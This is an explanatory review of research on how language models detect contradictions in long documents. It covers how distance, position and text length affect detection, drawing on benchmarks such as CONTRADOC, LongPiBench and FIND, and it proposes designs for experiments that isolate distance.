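# How distance and position affect the detection of contradictions in long texts by language models

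## What makes a contradiction in a long text hard to find?

Contradiction detection is the task of finding statements in a text that cannot all be true. A language model can usually tell that two sentences conflict when it has only those two to compare, but it often misses the same conflict inside a long document. Several things change when the two sentences become part of a long text, including the distance between them, which people commonly blame for the missed contradictions.

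A 200-page contract for the sale of a machine might promise a 24-month warranty on page 3 and a 12-month warranty on page 180, in an annex copied from an older contract. Anyone who saw the two clauses side by side would notice the conflict at once, but a lawyer who reads straight through reaches the second clause many hours after the first.

A model's context is all the text it receives at once. Researchers measure its length in tokens, the units in which a model processes text, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. At 600 tokens a page, the contract is 120,000 tokens long. A contradiction consists of two or more statements about the same thing that cannot all be true. The distance between these statements is the amount of text that separates them, in tokens or sentences. A statement's position is where it falls between the beginning and end of the context. The 24-month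 clause is 1.5% of the way through the contract and the 12-month clause is 90% of the way through, so the distance between them is about 106,000 tokens.

Missed contradictions cause trouble in contracts, financial and scientific reports, long conversations, and long texts that models write. Looking for them also takes a long time. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025) interviewed experts for their FIND benchmark, who estimated that checking the tables in one financial document takes four hours on average. *LegalWiz* (2025), a paper on legal documents, describes subtle inconsistencies in long documents as a challenge for both humans and models.

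### What counts as a contradiction

In strict logic, two sentences contradict each other if they cannot both be true. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, considered this definition too narrow to be useful and counted two sentences as contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to both be true. By their standard, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although each could have sold the other a boat.

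They also required that the two sentences concern the same event or thing. A report that Pluto's moon is 25 miles across does not contradict a report that Titan is 5,100 kilometres across. Similarly, a clause on page 95 that gives the machine's batteries a 12-month warranty does not contradict the machine's 24-month warranty. The battery clause is a distractor, a piece of text that resembles the relevant statements but is not part of the contradiction.

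Some contradictions take more understanding to detect than others. De Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 contradictions from news, Wikipedia and similar sources. A little over half involved a mismatched number or date, a negation or a pair of antonyms, which a program can often catch without understanding the full sentence. Others require knowing what a word implies. The claim that police defused the rockets contradicts the claim that the rockets injured 100 people, but a reader has to know what defusing does to see it. The warranty contradiction is of the type that is easy to detect, so any difficulty in finding it must come from the rest of the contract.

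### From a pair of sentences to a whole document

Most early work on the problem was on natural language inference (NLI), in which a system receives two short texts and classifies their relation as entailment, contradiction or neither. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues collected 570,152 such pairs. They showed workers a photo caption and asked for a sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. One example caption in their instructions was "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction.

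"A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other only if they refer to the same boat. Bowman and colleagues reduced that doubt by having both sentences describe the scene in a single photo. A system that works on these pairs has the advantage that somebody has already chosen the two sentences and that they are very probably about the same thing. The sentences are also short, averaging 14 tokens for the first and 8 for the second.

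In a long text, a model has to find the conflicting statements before it can compare them. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, tested the model Gemma-4-31B with and without that search. It scored 87 out of 100 at judging whether a given pair of clauses from two accounts of the same topic conflicted, but 49 when it was given the two full accounts and had to extract every conflicting pair. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, because the second task also penalises a model for copying out the wrong stretch of text.

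The search is large because there are many possible pairs of statements. In a text with n statements, each can pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A text with 100 statements has 4,950 pairs. The contract, at ten statements a page, has 20 times as many statements (2,000) and about 400 times as many pairs (1,999,000).

As a text gets longer, the work of looking up a single fact grows much more slowly than the work of finding a contradiction. In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who wants to know when a company was founded can check each of 100 documents once. For their own contradiction test, they hid three contradictory pairs among claims from medical abstracts and varied the text's length. A typical example held 56 claims, or 1,540 pairs, at about 2,000 tokens, and 762 claims,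 or 289,941 pairs, at about 32,000 tokens. The number of pairs to search for the same number of contradictions grew 188-fold while the text grew sixteenfold.

This count is a worst case. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) notes that random pairs of snippets almost never discuss the same subject, so it planted contradictions only in snippets that shared at least two uncommon terms. A candidate pair is two passages that a person or program selects in this way for a closer check because they might contradict each other. A lawyer who lists the dozen clauses that mention a warranty has 66 pairs to compare instead of two million. But the list misses any clause that describes a warranty without using the word "warranty", such as one that says the seller "will repair defects free of charge for one year".

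Another way to reduce the number of pairs to check is to split the text into chunks and check each one separately. A 20-page chunk has 200 statements and 19,900 pairs, but statements on page 3 are then never compared with those on page 180.

A language model that receives the whole contract doesn't work through the pairs one at a time either, so the number of pairs gives the size of the search but doesn't describe the steps the model takes. Singhal and colleagues still expect difficulty to increase with the number of pairs, a hypothesis for experiments to test.

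### Length, distance, position and the number of statements

Four properties of a contradiction in a long text are easy to confuse: the total length of the text, the distance between the clashing statements, their positions, and the number of statements that a checker must combine to see the conflict. Three of them are tied together by arithmetic. If the text is L tokens long and the two statements lie at fractions p and q of the way through, the distance between them is L × (q − p). Nobody can change one term of that equation and leave all the others alone. The warranty contract shows what happens:

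| Change to the contract | Length (tokens) | Distance (tokens) | Position of 24-month clause | Position of 12-month clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120,000 | 106,000 | 1.5% | 90% |
| 100 pages added between the clauses | 180,000 | 166,000 | 1% | 93% |
| 100 pages added at the end | 180,000 | 106,000 | 1% | 60% |
| 12-month clause moved to page 13 | 120,000 | 6,000 | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| 24-month clause moved to page 170 | 120,000 | 6,000 | 85% | 90% |

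Adding pages between the clauses increases both length and distance, so either may be the reason a checker then fails. Adding pages at the end keeps the distance fixed but shifts the second clause from near the end towards the middle. In the last two rows, the clauses are equally close, but one pair is at the start of the contract and the other is near its end. To isolate distance, an experimenter has to hold the length constant and test near and far pairs at many positions. Added pages usually bring new statements and distractors too, which is another reason to be careful with results about length alone.

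A contradiction can also depend on more than two statements. Suppose that on page 3 the seller grants a warranty for as long as the service plan runs, on page 90 sets the service plan at 24 months, and on page 180 limits the warranty to 12 months. Any two of these clauses are compatible, but all three cannot hold together. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) call this a conditional contradiction in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*. Their example is a family that always spends its winter vacation in the tropics and also goes skiing every winter. Both statements can be true until a third limits the family to one vacation a year.

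Any method that compares only two statements at a time will miss such cases. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) contains collections of 700 memos with 2,500 statements, in which 15 memos conflict with the rest. In one example, a memo lists Ms. Lee as the teacher of Algebra 101, another schedules her for Monday at 9 a.m., and a third schedules the teacher of Algebra 101 for Friday at 2 p.m. A checker could judge all 3,123,750 pairs of statements and find nothing wrong with her timetable. A text with n statements has n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, which is 1.3 billion for the 2,000 statements of the contract.

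People, too, seem to find contradictions harder to recognise when they depend on three documents. In a small check by Gokul and colleagues, annotators recognised 84 of 100 contradictions within one document or between two, but only 17 of 40 that needed three. A model had written the examples, so some of the 23 that the annotators rejected may not have been contradictions.

A contradiction that involves more statements also tends to span more of the text. On average, two statements placed at random are a third of the text's length apart, while three span half of it. If a checker does worse on contradictions that involve three statements, the greater distance could be part of the reason.

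### Open search and targeted check

The difficulty depends as much on the task as on the text. In an open search, the checker looks for any contradiction, with no hint of what it concerns. In a targeted check, the checker receives one statement and looks for whatever contradicts it. An open search of the contract covers 1,999,000 pairs, while a targeted check that starts from the 24-month clause covers 1,999, and the checker also knows it is looking for something about warranties.

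Singhal and colleagues built both tasks from the same kind of material to make them comparable. In the targeted version, a model receives a claim, for instance that CT screening reduced cancer deaths compared with chest X-rays, and has to find the one claim in the collection that reports the opposite. In the open version, it receives only the collection. A good score on the targeted task shows that a model can locate and recognise a conflict once it knows the subject, but it is weak evidence that the model would have found the same conflict unprompted.

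### Recall and precision

Simple accuracy is a poor measure for an open search. If the contract contains 20 contradictory pairs, a checker that answers "no contradiction" for every pair is right 99.999% of the time but finds none of them. Researchers therefore report recall, the share of the real contradictions that a checker finds, and precision, the share of its reports that are real contradictions. If a checker reports 10 pairs and 8 of them are real contradictions, its precision is 80% (8 of 10) and its recall is 40% (8 of 20). Many papers combine the two into a score called F1, which is high only when both are high.

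A checker can have high precision if it rarely reports anything. If it reports only the most blatant of the contract's 20 contradictions, its precision is 100% and its recall is 5%. Such caution is understandable because there are so many harmless pairs. A checker that examined every pair and wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless ones would produce about 2,000 false reports. Even if it also found all 20 contradictions, its precision would be about 1%.

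Real models have behaved much like the cautious checker. *CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) asked several models whether documents contradicted themselves. GPT-3.5 had a precision of 100% but a recall of 0.2%, which amounts to one correct "yes" for 449 contradictory documents. GPT-4 had a precision of 97% and a recall of 8%. Both models are now old, but Gokul and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in four later models.

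Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the use. Lovering and colleagues observe that inconsistencies are often hard to find but easy to verify, so an auditor may be willing to dismiss several false alarms for each real error. Precision is also harder to measure, because experimenters usually know only the contradictions they planted, and a report that matches none of them may still be correct. For example, GPT-5's unmatched reports often identified real errors that a document's original writers had overlooked.

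## Are contradictions harder to find when the two statements lie far apart?

Distance seems likely to make a contradiction harder to find, since a person who reaches the 12-month warranty on page 180 has to remember a clause from page 3. Li and colleagues expected this when they built *CONTRADOC*. They cite two psychological studies, Otero and Kintsch (1992) and Graesser and McMahen (1993), as evidence that people struggle to spot contradictions in unfamiliar informative texts, particularly when the contradictory statements are far apart. Gokul and colleagues cite the same studies only for the broader point that people struggle with the task, so it isn't clear how much of the research on human readers concerns distance.

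More recent tests confirm that people miss many contradictions, but the results don't separate near contradictions from far ones, so they don't show that distance is the reason. Li and colleagues gave people 75 contradictory documents mixed with 75 sound ones, and the readers recognised and located 26.7% of the contradictions. GPT-4 managed 34.7% on the same documents. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, had two professional web novelists look for 1,000 errors planted in 200 stories, and they found 171. The novelists finished all the stories in two days, for a dollar a story, so haste may explain some of the missed errors.

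A language model also differs from a human reader because the whole text stays available to it. Most language models use a mechanism called attention, which can connect the token the model is processing directly to any earlier token, however far back. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *WildTrace* that some models make these long-range connections in only some of their layers, and others keep a compressed version of the earlier text. Distance could therefore matter for some models and not for others.

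### Contradictions a few sentences apart

Each of the 449 contradictory documents in *CONTRADOC* contains one planted contradiction. The documents are news articles, Wikipedia articles and story summaries of 100 to 2,200 tokens. GPT-4 picked out statements in each document and wrote a contradiction of each, in two wordings. A program either replaced the original statement with the new sentence (271 documents) or added the new sentence elsewhere in the text (178 documents). When the original was replaced, the new sentence had to contradict something else in the document. For example, the second paragraph of a news report may give a new number of patients while the sixth still gives the old one.

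The program kept only versions that scored well on two automatic measures of fluency. Two annotators then checked that each contradiction was genuine and recorded its type and the distance from the planted sentence to the nearest evidence against it. They labelled this distance "intra" for a clash within one sentence, "local" for statements up to four sentences apart and "global" for anything further. The annotators agreed on this label 88% of the time, and when they disagreed, the researchers used the label for the shorter distance.

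Li and colleagues told the models that each document contained one contradiction and asked for the five sentences most likely to show it. A model succeeded if the planted sentence was among its five. Random picks would succeed 16% of the time.

| Distance between the statements | Documents | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one sentence (intra) | 73 | 37.0% | 50.7% |
| Up to four sentences (local) | 220 | 38.6% | 63.2% |
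| More than four sentences (global) | 155 | 51.0% | 89.0% |

The researchers had expected the opposite. GPT-4 scored 26 points higher on global contradictions than on local ones, a gap much too large to be due to chance with this many documents.

They attribute this to an uneven spread of contradiction types. GPT-4 found 87.7% of the contradictions involving numbers and 85.1% of those involving negation, but only 61.4% of those about opinions and 50.0% of those about feelings. The types also varied by kind of document. Contradictions about feelings appeared in 40% of the stories but only about 5% of the Wikipedia articles. If the far pairs were mostly about numbers and the near pairs mostly about feelings, the far pairs would look easier even if distance had no effect.

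A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model finds 90% of easy contradictions and 50% of hard ones, at any distance. If 80% of the far group is easy, the model finds 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of it. If only 40% of the near group is easy, the model finds 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%. The detection rate is 16 points higher for the far group even though distance has no effect. The mix can even hide a real drop caused by distance. If distance lowered both rates in the far group by ten points, to 80% and 40%, the model would still find 72% of that group, compared with 66% of the near group.

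The mix of contradiction types probably doesn't fully explain GPT-4's score of 89.0% on the far group. Even if that group contained only contradictions about numbers, the easiest type, the expected score would be slightly lower, at 87.7%. GPT-4 also did better on Wikipedia articles (82.0%) than on stories (62.4%), so some combinations of contradiction type and document type may be easier than the average for either.

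The scoring may also have helped. A model had to identify only the planted sentence, not the statement it contradicted. A sentence about something that isn't mentioned nearby might look out of place, and a model could choose it for that reason without connecting it to the distant statement.

Type and distance are also correlated in contradictions that nobody planted. Li, Guo and colleagues collected contradictions from stories that language models wrote to a target length of 8,000 to 10,000 words. On average, the two statements were 31.0% of the story's length apart in contradictions about geography, 29.7% in those about dates and times, and 23.8% in those about quantities, but only 4.7% in slips in narrative perspective, such as a change from "she" to "I". Comparing near and far contradictions in these stories would therefore largely mean comparing different types.

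Those averages cover only the contradictions that an automatic checker caught. Li, Guo and colleagues tested the checker on the same 1,000 planted errors they gave to the novelists, and it found 550. If it tends to miss distant contradictions, the true averages are larger.

Researchers still use *CONTRADOC*, for example in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026). But the longest documents in *CONTRADOC* would fill less than four pages of the warranty contract, so it can't show how well models detect contradictions across 100 pages.

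### Conflicts between retrieved documents

Many systems answer a question by fetching documents from a collection and giving them to a model. Gokul and colleagues tested whether models notice when such documents contradict each other. They used documents from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia. They had Claude 3 Sonnet take a sentence from one document, rewrite it to suggest the opposite and continue it into a passage of up to about 200 words. They then added this passage to the set as a separate document, either near the original or far from it, and asked models whether the documents contained conflicting information.

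Most models did about as well, or slightly better, when the conflicting documents were far apart as when they were close together. The biggest difference was for Claude 3 Sonnet, whose accuracy was 18.8 percentage points higher for far documents than for near ones. When the researchers asked it to think step by step before answering, the difference shrank to 0.7 points. The gap seems to have come from how the model approached the question rather than from a fixed limit on its ability to connect the documents.

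In the same experiments, contradictions within a single document, where the two statements are usually closest, were harder to detect than contradictions between two documents. This too runs against the expectation that distance makes contradictions harder to find. Llama 3.3 70B detected 89.0% of the contradictions between documents but 33.3% of those within one. Claude 3 Sonnet, with step-by-step prompting, detected 83.1% and 45.4%, respectively.

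However, these two groups differ in more than distance. In one example of a contradiction between documents, both describe the same Supreme Court case in nearly the same words, but one says that religious duty was a defence to a criminal charge and the other says it was not. Documents that open almost identically are easy to recognise as a pair. In a single document, a model has to pick out the planted passage from everything else the document says about its subject.

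All of these results have two limits. The models only had to answer yes or no, so a model that said yes for the wrong reason still got credit. The texts were also short. HotpotQA's documents are paragraphs of a few sentences each, and at 100 tokens apiece, even 20 of them would total 2,000 tokens, or a little over three pages of the contract. The distances tested were therefore much shorter than the 106,000 tokens between the two warranty clauses.

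### Distance in a text of 32,000 tokens

The most systematic test of distance in longer texts didn't involve contradictions. In *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced a benchmark called LongPiBench. In one task, a model has to copy every row for a given country from a large table of people. About ten rows match. The researchers kept the total length at 32,000 tokens and varied only the spacing between the matching rows.

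They used 16 levels of spacing. If the text is L tokens long and contains n relevant pieces, the gap between one piece and the next at level l is

gap = L/(n − 1) × (l − 1)/15.

With 32,000 tokens and ten pieces, the gap between one matching row and the next is zero at level 1, where the rows are adjacent, 237 tokens at level 2, and 3,556 tokens at level 16, where the rows are spread over the whole table. The results table below gives the share of matching rows that models copied out.

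| Model | Adjacent | 237 tokens apart | 3,556 tokens apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100.0% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100.0% | 84.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100.0% | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.0% | 39.0% | 42.5% |
| Average of 11 models | 96.2% | 69.0% | 67.1% |

Spacing clearly mattered, but scores did not fall steadily with distance. The average fell by 27 points when a gap of 237 tokens was placed between the rows, and by only two more when the gap grew to 15 times that size. One possible reason is that adjacent rows form a block that a model can copy in one go. Once other rows come between them, the model has to find each one separately, and it may not matter much whether the next is 200 or 3,000 tokens away. If so, the experiment measured the effect of scattering the rows more than the effect of distance.

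In tests of the Qwen 2.5 family by Tian and colleagues, the 7B model lost 52.5 points between adjacent rows and the widest spacing, while the 72B model lost 17. They concluded that making a model larger brings only minor improvements on this problem, but the difference within this family looks more than minor.

The effect also depended on the task. In a second task, models had to pick the ten Wikipedia passages most helpful for answering a question. Three models scored between 99.7% and 100% when the passages were adjacent, and between 96% and 98% when they were furthest apart. In a third task, models had to write code from a long manual. Claude Haiku's score fell from 67.5% to 53.0% as the distance grew, while GPT-4o mini scored about 55% at both the shortest and longest distances, with large swings in between.

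These results may carry over to contradictions, since a model looking for a contradiction also has to bring together separate pieces of a text. But in the table task the model never has to compare two rows, because a row for China matches the request whatever the other rows contain. The request also tells the model what to look for, as in a targeted check. In an open search, nothing marks the 24-month clause as important until the model connects it with the 12-month clause, so distance could hurt performance more than it did in the table task.

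If the pattern did carry over, two conflicting sentences would become harder to match once a paragraph separated them, but moving the second one from page 13 to page 180 would make little further difference.

### Contradictions up to 100,000 words apart

Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, planted contradictory statements much farther apart. They were testing DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model they used to count inconsistencies in stories written by a system they were developing to write novels. If the model missed contradictions between distant passages, long novels would seem more consistent than they were.

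They took stories of about 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 words and added a pair of contradictory statements to each. The later statement was always in the last 10,000 words or so, where the judge had to report any contradiction. They put the earlier one in the opening chapter, halfway between the start of the story and that final part, or just before the final part. The greatest distance was about 101,000 words, or roughly 130,000 tokens, which is longer than the whole warranty contract. They tested 120 of these contradictions, ten for each combination of length and placement.

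The judge reported all 120 contradictions and assigned 119 to the correct one of five broad categories. Wan and Chen found no significant correlation between distance and detection (Kendall's τ = 0.06, p = 0.46, where a τ of zero means no relationship). These results are strong evidence that a capable model can connect two explicit statements across the length of a novel.

This result is weaker evidence that distance makes no difference. The judge reported every contradiction, so its detection rate could not have been higher for near pairs than for far ones. Ten successes out of ten at the greatest distance are also compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, since a judge with that rate would still get all ten right about one time in 20.

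The planted statements were also easy to connect. Wan and Chen call them explicit and conspicuous. To make scoring automatic, they gave each pair a unique marker that appeared exactly twice in the story. This marker is a clue that the two statements are linked, which contradictory clauses in a real contract may lack.

The judge reported an error for 100% of the real contradictions, but also for 79% of the 24 harmless pairs that Wan and Chen planted, in which the two statements were consistent with each other. These false alarms arose mostly because the inserted text didn't match the style of the story. The separation is clearer when we count only reports of the specific type of error that Wan and Chen had planted. The judge reported that type for 117 of the 120 contradictions (97.5%) and wrongly reported it for 25% of the harmless pairs.

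The choice of judge made a large difference. In an earlier trial with a weaker model, detection fell from 93% in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words to 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000 words. The longer stories also contained far more text to search, so the drop may not be due to distance.

Chen and colleagues offer some evidence from unaltered texts. Their benchmark has 481 questions about technical reports and works of fiction, the longest of them over a million tokens. None of the questions requires finding a contradiction, but some require the related skill of comparing distant passages. One question, about a novel of roughly 950,000 tokens, concerns two characters who wrongly appear guilty because letters went astray. The evidence about one character is 9% of the way through and the evidence about the other is about 80% through, so some 670,000 tokens separate them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored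 96.7 out of 100 on this question, while GPT-5.1 scored 45.7 because it missed most of the second story.

A single question can't establish a trend, but it shows that success is possible at such distances. Across the benchmark, scores varied widely with the kind of connection a question required. Models averaged 70% on questions that asked for something meeting several scattered conditions, 61% on comparisons and 49% on questions about what would have happened otherwise. This is another reason to keep the type of contradiction constant when testing distance.

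*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, November 2026) provides little evidence about the effect of distance, although its benchmark came close to varying it. Models received a chain of five if-then rules and a statement that contradicted one of the steps, along with up to 128 irrelevant rules, which would generally put more text between the contradiction and the chain. But the researchers stopped testing a model once it scored below 95%, and almost every model did so with just one irrelevant rule. The two models tested with all 128 almost never gave the expected answer, at any number of rules.

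The prompt also didn't specify what to answer when the rules conflicted, so some models may have detected the conflict and still answered "True". Islam and colleagues list "semantic distance" as a subject for future work, but this refers to how closely two statements are related in meaning, not how far apart they are in the text.

### How to test distance alone

A clean test would hold the length constant and use the same contradictory pair at every distance, so that the mix of contradiction types doesn't vary with distance. In the 120,000-token contract, for example, an experimenter can move one of the two warranty clauses by swapping it with a clause of equal length that plays no part in the contradiction. Every version of the contract then contains exactly the same sentences, and therefore the same number of statements and distractors. Both warranty clauses need to make sense anywhere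 in the contract, so neither can begin with words such as "this warranty" that depend on the sentence before.

Position is harder to control because distance limits it. If two clauses are 84,000 tokens apart, the first must be in the first 30% of the contract and the second in the last 30%, while two adjacent clauses can go anywhere. Tian and colleagues randomised where the first relevant row appeared, but they had the same problem at the widest spacing, where the rows span the whole table and can be arranged in only one way.

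One solution is to compare each far pair with two near pairs, one at each end of the gap:

| Version | 24-month clause | 12-month clause | Distance (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, early | 10% | 11% | 1,200 |
| Near, late | 79% | 80% | 1,200 |
| Far | 10% | 80% | 84,000 |

Suppose a model finds the contradiction in 90% of the "near, early" versions and 80% of the "near, late" ones. If distance has no effect, and the positions of the two clauses contribute equally and independently, the model should find the contradiction in about 85% of the far versions. If it finds only 75%, distance has lowered detection by ten percentage points. The assumption about positions may be wrong, so the experimenter should repeat the comparison at other places in the text and put the 12-month clause first in half of the versions.

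The scoring should require the model to name both clauses, so that it doesn't get credit for flagging an odd-looking sentence or guessing "yes" correctly. Each version also needs a control in which the two clauses agree, to show how often the model reports a contradiction just because someone inserted text. The contradictions must be hard enough that the model misses some of the near ones, or there will be nothing to compare.

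A test should use distances from adjacent sentences to almost the full length of the text, with several below 1,000 tokens, because the performance of the models in LongPiBench fell most in that range. Open searches and targeted checks need separate runs, since distance may affect only one of them.

The test also has to be large. If a model finds around 70% of the contradictions, a difference of less than nine points could easily be chance with 200 pairs at each distance. Detecting a difference of five points would take about 700 pairs at each distance, or somewhat fewer if the analysis compares results for the same pair across distances.

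## Does detection get worse as the text gets longer?

In most tests, models find a smaller share of the contradictions in longer texts. Length itself may not be the reason, because long documents also differ from short ones in subject, layout and the number of errors they already contain.

The most detailed evidence comes from FIND, a benchmark of mostly financial documents that Lovering and colleagues released in December 2025 and published in the Findings of ACL 2026. Its 375 test documents have a median length of 35,000 tokens, and a quarter of them exceed 78,000. At 120,000 tokens, the warranty contract would be among the longer ones.

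### How FIND scores an answer

Financial experts planted one inconsistency in each document. Of the 375 inconsistencies, 204 involve numbers. For example, a school district's table gives total enrolment as 5,155, although its rows add up to 5,208. Another 63 are conceptual, such as a company filing that lists revenue as a short-term liability although the company will not recognise it for more than a year. The other 108 are structural, such as a sentence that refers to the wrong table. The experts marked an average of five passages as evidence for each inconsistency, so many involve more than two statements.

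Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then searched the documents for inconsistencies. Each model had to list every one it found, quote the evidence and explain the conflict. Lovering and colleagues asked for a list because professionally prepared documents contain mistakes of their own, and a model allowed only one answer might report one of those.

Another model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each item on the list matched the planted inconsistency. A document counted as a success if at least one item matched. Each document has one planted inconsistency, so the share of successful documents is the tested model's recall. False reports don't lower this score. The researchers compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with human ones on 200 responses and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

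A second score compares the text a model quotes as evidence with the passages experts marked, character by character. GPT-5 scored only 33 out of 100 on it, although its recall was 64%. A model can describe the right conflict but quote more or less text than the expert marked, so recall is the better measure of detection.

### Recall in five kinds of document

The documents come from five sources, 75 from each. The table shows the recall of four models. The figures for GPT-5.5, a newer model, come from *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), an article by Kensho, the company that built FIND.

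| Source | Mean length (tokens) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US labour reports | 10,000 | 83% | 88% | 87% | 92% |
| Presale reports on bonds | 12,000 | 49% | 71% | 67% | 83% |
| Quarterly company filings | 63,000 | 20% | 61% | 73% | 84% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 23% | 45% | 52% | 63% |
| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 21% | 40% | 43% | 60% |
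| Average | 63,000 | 39% | 61% | 64% | 76% |

All four models did best on the shortest documents and much worse on the two longest kinds. But scores on the sources in between don't consistently fall as length increases. GPT-5 scored six points higher on quarterly filings than on presale reports, even though the filings are about five times as long. With 75 documents in each group, that difference could be chance, but if length had a strong effect, GPT-5 should have scored much lower on the filings.

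Labour reports and presale reports are almost equally long, yet all eleven models scored 17 to 39 points higher on the labour reports. A difference of 2,000 tokens can hardly explain that gap. Lovering and colleagues point out that labour reports tend to contain only a few tables and straightforward analysis, which makes their inconsistencies simpler. In a later summary, they describe the lower-scoring sources as "longer or more complicated", which leaves both explanations open.

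GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5 in every source, and most in presale reports and bond disclosures. GPT-5 missed 13% of the inconsistencies in labour reports and 57% of those in bond disclosures, while GPT-5.5 missed 8% and 40%. The gap between the two sources narrowed from 44 points to 32, partly because GPT-5 had little room for improvement on labour reports. The gap did not narrow in relative terms, since the miss rate in bond disclosures was about four times the rate in labour reports for GPT-5 and about five times for GPT-5.5.

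### Longer and shorter documents of the same kind

Comparing documents within a source removes many of these differences. Lovering and colleagues give the average recall of all eleven models for each source, in steps of 10,000 tokens. The table below combines those steps into wider ranges, with the number of documents in brackets. The percentages are lower than GPT-5's because the average includes several weak models.

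| Source | Under 10,000 tokens | 10,000–30,000 | 30,000–60,000 | 60,000–100,000 | Over 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour reports | 72% (52) | 56% (15) | 48% (7) | 0% (1) | – |
| Presale reports | 43% (32) | 33% (43) | – | – | – |
| Quarterly filings | – | 41% (13) | 27% (50) | 25% (6) | 22% (6) |
| Books | 100% (1) | 37% (14) | 30% (15) | 24% (15) | 13% (30) |
| Bond disclosures | – | 46% (4) | 23% (11) | 17% (21) | 17% (39) |

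Recall falls with length within every source. This is better evidence that length affects recall than the comparison between sources, because a long bond disclosure is more like a short one than like a labour report. Bond disclosures also look much easier when they are short. The four with 10,000 to 30,000 tokens had higher average recall than presale reports in the same range, although four documents are too few to rely on.

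Among documents of 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, average recall still varies by document type, from 33% for presale reports to 56% for labour reports.

Lovering and colleagues estimated the effect of length with a linear regression that controls for the source and for the type of inconsistency. In simplified form, it fits the equation

recall = source baseline + type adjustment + c × (length ÷ 10,000),

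where c is the change in recall for every 10,000 extra tokens. For both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, c is −2.6 percentage points. Take two quarterly filings with the same type of inconsistency, one 20,000 tokens long and the other 100,000. The difference is eight steps of 10,000 tokens, so GPT-5's expected recall is about 21 points lower for the longer filing. A direct comparison of labour reports with bond disclosures would suggest a steeper loss of about 3.9 points per step, because it treats every difference between the two sources as an effect of length.

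The estimate was negative for all eleven models, ranging from −1.0 for the smaller Gemma 3 model to −4.3 for OpenAI's o3. The Gemma model's small loss doesn't necessarily mean it is robust, because it found only 7% of the inconsistencies in quarterly filings and its recall could not fall much further.

The estimate that GPT-5 loses 2.6 points per 10,000 tokens is imprecise. Given its significance level (p between 0.01 and 0.05), the true loss could plausibly be anything from under one point to about five. The decline may also not be linear. In the table, recall drops by 16 points between the shortest labour reports and the next group, but barely changes between bond disclosures of 60,000 to 100,000 tokens and those over 100,000. A linear decline also could not continue for long, because at this rate recall would fall by 130 points over 500,000 tokens, which is impossible.

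### What else changes in a longer document

Lovering and colleagues call the association correlational, not causal. They compared different documents of varying lengths and did not test the same document with pages added or removed. A 100,000-token bond disclosure may have more intricate tables than a 20,000-token one, and a regression that controls only for source and type would attribute the effect of those tables to length.

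The mix of inconsistency types explains little of the difference in GPT-5's recall between document types. Structural inconsistencies make up 19% of those in labour reports, 33% in bond disclosures and 44% in books. GPT-5 found 54% of the structural inconsistencies, compared with 68% of numerical and 70% of conceptual ones. But if type alone determined its recall, GPT-5 would have found 66% of the inconsistencies in labour reports and 64% in bond disclosures, a gap of two percentage points instead of the observed 44.

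To save computing costs, the researchers also cut off inputs at 105,000 tokens, which shortened up to 83 of the 375 documents, depending on the model. Only the two Gemma models lost any of the marked evidence, and only in two documents. FIND therefore doesn't measure detection beyond 105,000 tokens. The cut-off may also help explain why recall levels off for the longest bond disclosures, since the models never received them in full.

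The 20,000-token limit on each response probably didn't affect GPT-5, whose responses averaged 10,000 tokens on bond disclosures. It may have affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose responses averaged 16,000 tokens on bond disclosures and 17,200 on quarterly filings, so some were probably close to the limit.

GPT-5's responses averaged 13,700 tokens for presale reports but only 8,600 for books about nine times as long. Some of the drop in recall may therefore come from the model doing less work per page rather than from an inability to handle longer text.

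Distance may also contribute, since contradictory passages can be farther apart in a long document. The researchers suggested to the annotators whether each document's inconsistency should be short-range or long-range, and Kensho confirms that the annotators deliberately varied how far apart the evidence was. But neither the December 2025 version of the paper nor Kensho's article gives separate recall figures for the two groups. The released annotations include the evidence passages, so other researchers could measure the distances and compare recall.

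### Errors that nobody planted

A long document can also contain many real errors, which the model may list instead of the planted one. Lovering and colleagues had experts grade GPT-5's reports on 25 documents from each of the five sources. On average across the sources, the experts judged 52.5% of the reports to be real inconsistencies. This was difficult even for experts, who agreed on only 59% of the reports before discussing their differences.

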